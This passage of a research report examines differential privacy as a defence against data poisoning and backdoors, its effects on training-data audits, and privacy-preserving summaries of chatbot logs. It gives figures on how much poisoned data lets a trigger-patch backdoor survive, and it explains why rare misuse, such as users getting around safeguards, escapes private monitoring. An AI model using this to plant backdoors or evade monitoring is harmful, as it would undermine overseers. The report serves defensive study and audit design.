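*Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?* (Jagielski and Oprea, 2021) argues that much of the protection comes from learning algorithms that are already hard to influence with a few bad records, and that differential privacy is not itself the defence. Waheed and colleagues also describe an earlier finding that private models can be more vulnerable to poisoning than ordinary ones, because privacy and poisoning reduce accuracy on the same records.

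That finding depends on using a non-private model as the baseline. Suppose a privately trained model misclassifies 20% of a group that an ordinary model gets right, and poisoning adds another 5 points. Compared with the clean ordinary model, the poisoned private model has lost 25 points of accuracy on that group, but the attack caused only 5 of them. The total still matters to the people affected, because they get the worse model. To judge private training as a defence, a researcher also needs to compare the poisoned private model with a clean private one.

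In *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) trace much of the disagreement to training settings and the amount of poisoned data. They fine-tuned the last layers of a pretrained image network on CIFAR-10 after adding a trigger patch to pictures from one class. More noise lowered both accuracy and the attack's success, but the trade-off depended on the optimizer. The effect of the clipping limit depended on the learning rate. With heavy noise, a low clipping limit and a low learning rate, the backdoor could survive even though accuracy fell. Razmi and colleagues suspect that such a model learns the repetitive trigger more easily than the varied pictures.

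At ε = 1, the backdoor failed when no more than 10% of the class (about 500 pictures) was poisoned, and accuracy fell by about 10%. Those 500 pictures were 1% of the dataset, the share at which the film review backdoor still worked about half the time. So no single number or share of poisoned records marks the limit of the defence in general.

Two alternatives to DP-SGD, PATE and label privacy, did well in the same tests. PATE, the method based on teachers' votes, worked best with no noise. Each teacher saw only a small part of the poisoned data, and a threshold discarded examples on which too few teachers agreed. Label privacy protects only each example's label. It suits this kind of attack because the attacker has to link the trigger to a wrong label, and randomizing the labels weakens that link. With 10% of the class poisoned, a label-private method called ALIBI kept the attack's success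 rate below 1% with an accuracy of 89.5%. DP-SGD reached 88.7% and took more than twice as long to train. Label privacy would not help against poisoned web text, which has no separate labels to randomize.

Clipping and noise probably both help protect against planted behaviour, in proportions that depend on the attack. Clipping helps most against a few records with very large gradients, and less when many records push the model in the same direction, as the repeated secrets did in Noor and colleagues' test.

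### Certified limits for image classifiers

A more careful calculation can give useful guarantees against more than a handful of poisoned records. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena et al., 2026) certifies the majority vote of many privately trained models rather than a single model's output. If nearly all the models give a picture the same label, changing a few training records cannot overturn the vote.

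When each record rarely enters a batch and the noise is strong, the whole training run behaves almost like a single release with Gaussian noise. One record can then shift the result by at most about

μ = q√T / σ

standard deviations, where q is the chance that a record enters a batch, T is the number of steps and σ is the noise multiplier. R records can shift it by Rμ. If a label wins a share p of the training runs, it keeps its majority as long as

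R < z(p) / μ

Here z(p) is the point on a bell curve below which a share p of outcomes fall. It is 2.33 for p = 99% and 3.09 for p = 99.9%.

For CIFAR-10, the paper trained on 50,000 pictures for eight passes, with batches of 128 and σ = 3. These settings give μ ≈ 0.048, or an ε of only about 0.15 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The first row below shows the formula's result for these settings, and the other rows show its results for more common privacy budgets.

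| ε (δ = 10⁻⁵) | Changed records covered, label wins 99% of runs | Changed records covered, label wins 99.9% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 48 | 64 |
| 1 | 8 | 11 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |

Even at ε = 0.15, the certificate therefore covers at most about 0.1% of the training pictures. Adding or removing a picture counts as one change, so replacing one counts as two. To certify against a backdoor, the defender must also add noise to the test picture, and the guarantee then covers only triggers that change the picture slightly.

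Saxena and colleagues also corrected a 2023 analysis by Shijie Liu and colleagues. Changing r records in the same batch can move the clipped sum r times as far as changing one, but Liu and colleagues had assumed that it could move the sum no further.

Other methods can certify predictions against more changed records without private training. If a developer splits the data into 100 parts, trains one model on each and has the models vote, a changed record affects only one vote, so overturning a unanimous result takes at least 50 changes. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, train thousands of models on small random samples and add noise to the pictures. On the easy task of telling handwritten ones from sevens, they certified correct answers for over 45% of test pictures when an attacker poisoned 2% of the training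 pictures (about 260) and could change each one only by a limited amount.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) gives a certificate for fine-tuning the last layer of a medical image classifier on very large batches. The certified accuracy fell to that of the original model only when about 600 labels per batch of 6,000 were wrong. This number is much higher partly because the original model was already trained and the attacker could change only labels.

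The vote-based certificates require many training runs. Showing with 95% confidence that a label wins at least 99% of the time takes about 300 models that all agree. That is feasible for a small image classifier, but pretraining a large language model 300 times would be too expensive.

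## How private training affects audits

An auditor may want to know what data a model learned from, why it behaves as it does, or how it will behave in use. Private training is designed to hide evidence about individual training records. It also limits how much of a model's behaviour any one record can explain, and its noise can change the model's decisions from one training run to the next.

### What the model was trained on

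Membership inference is usually an attack on privacy, but it can also provide evidence about training data. An author might use it to show that a company trained on their book without permission. A customer might check whether a company kept their messages out of the training data, as promised, and an evaluator might check whether test questions leaked into it.

Differential privacy limits auditors as much as attackers in detecting whether a text was used in training. At ε = 2, any test that wrongly flags 1% of the texts left out of training can correctly flag at most about 7.4% of the texts that were included.

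The limit applies to one record, but a book usually fills many. With VaultGemma's unit of 1,024 tokens, a novel of 100,000 tokens takes up about 98 records. An auditor can combine weak evidence from all of them, which isn't possible with a single private email. If each record independently shifts the test's score by a tenth of a standard deviation, the combined evidence is about one standard deviation for the novel and about three for a benchmark with 1,000 questions in separate records.

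These tests are weak even on ordinary language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran one of the strongest, LiRA, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. For each attack, they trained 128 reference models, each on a random half of a pool of web text. For every text, they compared the target model's prediction error with the errors of reference models trained on it and of those that were not. The table gives the AUC for telling texts in the target model's training data from texts left out of it, where guessing gives 0.5.

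| Model size (parameters) | Training | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 85 million | One pass | 0.699 |
| 302 million | One pass | 0.689 |
| 1 billion | One pass | 0.553 |
| 44 million | All the data once | 0.620 |
| 44 million | Half the data twice | 0.744 |
| 140 million | Ten passes | 0.797 |

The AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model trained in the usual way, with one pass over about 20 tokens per parameter. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA most confidently flagged for one model, 713 had been in the training data, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. Changing the order of the training data could easily flip the verdict on an individual text. A text can also leave a detectable trace in a model that would almost never reproduce it. Hayes and colleagues could not extract any of the 713 texts in practice, and the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

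An outside auditor would usually do worse, because few can afford to train 128 copies of a large model or know what data to train them on. Some tests that need less computation seemed to do better, with AUCs of about 0.8, but they compared older texts with texts written after the model's training data ended, so they may have detected how recent a text was rather than whether the model had seen it. In controlled comparisons, these tests were often barely better than guessing. The random strings that Rossi et al. proposed for audits avoid this problem, but only some documents contain them.

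The models in these experiments are small by current standards, so the exact figures may not hold for the largest models, but the general caution still seems to apply. RC Trust's *When language models remember too much*, a report on an October 2026 talk by the computer scientist Ivan Habernal, describes membership inference as evidence, but not definitive proof, that a book was in the training data.

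### Copyright, consent and leaked test questions

How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to establish. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright. Most challenge training on copyrighted works, but a newer question is whether the finished model contains a copy. In November 2025, a Munich court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics. An English court decided that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs.

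Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find that a model contains a work only if someone can extract it without much difficulty. Private training would help a developer under that standard, at least for works that appear in few records. It would not settle whether the developer was allowed to copy the work for training. In current cases over training, developers generally admit the copying and defend it as fair use. If the developer of a privately trained model denied copying a work, the work's author would probably need the company's data records, because testing the model might not produce enough evidence.

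Someone who refused consent is in a similar position. The company used their messages, but the model may contain almost nothing about them, so the person has little chance of proving that use from the model.

Leaked test questions are different, because an evaluator mainly wants to know whether the leak raised the score. When a question appears in only one record, private training weakens both the evidence of the leak and its effect, much as noise protects the reusable holdout. But the formal guarantee does not rule out a raised score, because even at ε = 2 it allows one record to have a large effect on a multiple-choice answer. Many websites also copy popular benchmarks, so a private model could learn the answers from many records.

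### Tracing a behaviour to its source

Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice and an auditor suspects that one web page is responsible. Let p be the probability that private training produces a model with this behaviour, and p′ the probability without that page. If the page is one record, the definition of differential privacy gives p ≤ e^ε × p′ + δ, so

p′ ≥ (p − δ) / e^ε

Applying the definition to the models that *don't* show the behaviour gives another limit, which is stronger when p is close to 1:

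p′ ≥ 1 − δ − e^ε × (1 − p)

The table shows the higher of the two limits, ignoring δ.

| Probability with the page | Minimum without it, ε = 0.5 | ε = 2 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 6.8% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 84% | 26% | 0.03% |
| 99% | 98% | 93% | 0.03% |

At ε = 2, a behaviour that appears in 99% of training runs with a given page would still appear in at least 93% of runs without it. The auditor can then reject the claim that the page was necessary for the behaviour. At ε = 8, the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

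The auditor usually has only one trained model and does not know p. If the behaviour appears in 5% of runs, a single page could account for most of that, because at ε = 2 the behaviour could appear in as few as 0.7% of runs without the page. The formula also describes an average over fresh training noise, so it does not show what this particular run would have produced with the same noise and one page fewer.

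A group of pages can matter even when no single page does. Under the formula, removing ten pages at ε = 2 could make a behaviour that appears in nearly every run appear in only about one run in 500 million. So even after an auditor has ruled out every page individually, the behaviour may still come from one website, a common misconception or an attacker who planted a backdoor with hundreds of documents.

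### Influence estimates and interpretability

Influence estimates rank training examples by how much a model's output would change without each of them. In a private model, most of these changes should be small, which makes them hard to measure. Suppose an auditor retrains a model with and without one record and notes only whether a behaviour appears. To detect a change from 50% to 49% with a difference of two standard errors, the auditor needs about 20,000 runs of each kind. Detecting a change of 20 points takes about 50 runs of each kind. Removing a whole website or topic makes more sense, although even one extra run takes a lot of compute for a large language model. Methods that estimate influence without retraining need less compute, but they will produce a ranking even if the true differences are close to zero.

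Publishing the most influential examples can also undo the privacy protection, because the auditor has to go back to the original data to find them. *SoK*, a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy, reports that attackers can use explanations of a model's decisions to infer who was in the training data. Outliers and unusual members of minority groups are at greater risk, partly because they are more likely to appear in the explanations.

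Interpretability methods that examine only the finished model do not have this problem. The post-processing property means that nothing an auditor finds in the model's weights or internal activity can weaken the privacy guarantee. The guarantee also does not make the model's internal workings easier or harder to understand, since it concerns only how the model depends on its training data.

Examining the internals of a private model can reveal what it failed to learn. Zhang and colleagues' analysis of small networks did this for rare patterns. An auditor could look for a similar loss in a larger model, where good average accuracy might hide it. The finding might apply only to the model examined, because another training run adds different random noise.

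### Decisions that change between training runs

Two private models trained on the same data with the same settings can make different decisions about the same person. Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training*, measured how often this happens. If a share p of training runs gives a person a positive decision, their disagreement score is

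disagreement = 4p(1 − p)

The score is 0 if every run gives the same answer and 1 if the runs split evenly.

The results come from 5,000 simple classifiers trained at each privacy level on medical and financial records, and 50 neural networks trained at each level on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Performance is AUC for the medical data and accuracy for the photographs. The last column gives the 95th percentile, the disagreement score that only 5% of cases exceed.

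| Data | Training records | ε | Performance | Average disagreement | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 622 | 0.5 | 76% | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| | | 2.5 | 85% | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| Choice of contraception | 1,104 | 0.5 | 58% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| | | 2.5 | 68% | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 2.2 | 65% | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| | | 5.6 | 71% | 0.06 | 0.59 |

One 56-year-old patient in the tumour data had a malignant tumour. At ε = 2.5, about 84% of the models classified it correctly. At ε = 0.5, only 58% did, and the other 42% classified it as benign.

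Averages can look stable even when individual decisions are not. On the photographs, accuracy at ε = 2.2 varied between runs by only about 0.3 percentage points, yet some decisions were close to coin tosses. The average disagreement looks low partly because Kulynych and colleagues treated each of the ten classes as a separate yes-or-no decision, and most of those are easy.

The medical datasets are tiny, and a poor model will be inconsistent anyway. To test whether low accuracy was the full explanation, the team also used artificial data with a single best non-private classifier. Private classifiers within one percentage point of its accuracy still had disagreement of up to 0.8 on some examples, so more accurate private training would not always make decisions consistent. The evidence for neural networks is less clear, because non-private networks also vary between runs and the CIFAR-10 results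 include only private ones.

Disagreement also varied between groups. In the contraception data, the training noise affected decisions about people aged 16 to 30 more than decisions about people between 30 and 40. This difference shrank at smaller ε, but only because nearly everyone's decisions became close to random.

Once training ends, the noise is fixed, and the same model gives the same patient the same answer every time. An auditor can test the deployed model directly, but the results may not hold after the company retrains it. Checking the training method requires many training runs. By Kulynych and colleagues' bound, 5,000 runs are enough to estimate how much the resulting models disagree about one person to within 0.08, with 95% confidence. Covering 10,000 people takes only about 3.5 times as many runs, which is feasible for a small classifier but not for a large language model.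 Publishing these estimates would also reveal something about the training data, so the company would have to add noise to them or accept a weaker privacy guarantee.

### Failures that averages hide

Disagreement scores measure whether decisions are consistent, but a private model can be consistently wrong about a small group. Suppose a group makes up 1% of users and private training lowers its accuracy from 90% to 50%. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 points. A random test of 1,000 users has a sampling error of about one point, so the auditor would probably not notice. The test would also include only about ten members of the group. By testing 100 members, the auditor could measure the group's accuracy to within about ten points.

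A developer can also measure the group's accuracy on the training data. *What You See is What You Get* showed that, under strong privacy, this is a fair estimate of the group's accuracy on new data. An outside auditor usually has no access to the training data.

Detecting rare behaviours takes even larger tests. An auditor needs about 30,000 random trials to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 10,000 uses. Even that many trials may not reveal a backdoor, because its trigger may never come up.

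### Private summaries of usage logs

Auditors could learn more from millions of users' conversations with a model, but these chat logs contain medical, financial and family secrets. Differential privacy can help by protecting the logs instead of the training data.

AI companies already study their logs through summaries. Anthropic Insights, a tool formerly called Clio, groups similar conversations and has a language model describe each group. Anthropic says that each published finding must represent a meaningful diversity of users. The tool has no formal privacy guarantee, and *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) shows that summaries protected only by such rules can leak private details.

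Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, describe a Google system that provides such a guarantee. It works in five steps:

1. A language model summarizes each conversation, and another program turns the summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. A private clustering algorithm finds the centres of groups of similar conversations.
3. The system adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups that appear too small.
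4. A language model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common ones.
5. A language model writes a description of each group from those keywords alone.

The last model is never given a conversation, so it cannot leak one, even if someone writes a message designed to trick it. But the guarantee covers each conversation individually, not everything one user writes.

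Liu and colleagues tested Urania on public chat logs and measured how many topics from a non-private version also appeared in the private summaries. The first column is the total privacy budget for all the steps.

| Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|
| No privacy | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the largest finite budget to 300 at the smallest. Yet at every budget, a language model judge preferred the private summary of a conversation to the non-private one in 62% to 70% of comparisons. A summary can be clear and well written even when most topics are missing from the report. Liu and colleagues could not tell which topics disappeared first.

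Google has since used Urania on a much larger scale. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, studied 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images. They published about 830 groups, ranging from floor plans to pictures of people crying with celebrities in convenience stores, with a total ε of at most 0.04. Random sampling makes such a small ε possible. For example, if each conversation had a 1% chance of being sampled, an analysis with ε = 1.6 would have an overall ε of about 0.04.

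Nobody reads the conversations under this method, so nobody can check the labels. Tucker-Ray and colleagues therefore treat their results as directions and rough rankings rather than precise figures. They also could not link conversations by the same user, so an auditor using this method would miss misuse spread over several chats.

Newer systems address some of Urania's weaknesses. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that Urania's quality falls quickly at small ε because it can no longer find sensible groups. Calliope instead counts keywords privately and prompts a language model to propose topics from those common enough to pass a threshold. With a smaller privacy budget, fewer keywords pass and the topics become broader. If none pass, the language model proposes topics from its general knowledge, which an auditor could mistake for topics found in the logs.

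Private methods also tend to report one attribute at a time, according to *SHIP* (2026), which presents another such system. A report might give the share of conversations in Portuguese and the share about medication, but not the share that are both, which an auditor looking for bad medical advice in Portuguese would need.

### Rare incidents in private summaries

Calliope's threshold keeps rare events out of its reports. If each conversation contributes up to five keywords, with ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, a keyword needs a noisy count of more than about 80 conversations to appear. A keyword that occurs in 20 conversations has less than a 1 in 500,000 chance of appearing. If 20 people had all found the same way to get dangerous instructions from a chatbot, the report would almost certainly leave it out.

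A better algorithm could lower the threshold, but the privacy guarantee limits how far. Suppose an auditor treats some pattern in Google's published results as an alarm, and the alarm goes off by chance 1% of the time. At ε = 0.04, one conversation can raise that rate to at most 1.04%, and 50 conversations to at most 7.4%. For any such alarm to go off half the time, there must be at least 98 conversations about the same incident.

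Private synthetic conversations would have a similar weakness. Auditors could read them one by one to study common requests and typical replies, but rare incidents would probably be missing, as rare facts were in the *ContinuousBench* experiments. A synthetic log could also contain invented incidents, and auditors could not tell them from real ones.

Outside researchers have already met some of these difficulties with Anthropic's tool, even without privacy noise. In a pilot, three research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations through summaries (Anthropic, 2026). Claude sorted the conversations by answering the researchers' questions about them, and a badly worded question could produce misleading categories. The researchers practised on public chat logs they could read, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude's logs.

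Anthropic also altered or removed some categories that described how users had got around its safeguards, which is information an auditor investigating those safeguards would want. The affected categories made up less than 5% of each study, and the company told the researchers what it had changed.

*CanaryBench (2026)*, a test of leaks from conversation summaries, recommends a minimum group size but warns that overly restrictive analysis can hinder safety monitoring. Companies can publish common patterns of use from private summaries, but to find rare incidents they need another source, such as user reports or a safety team with permission to read flagged conversations.
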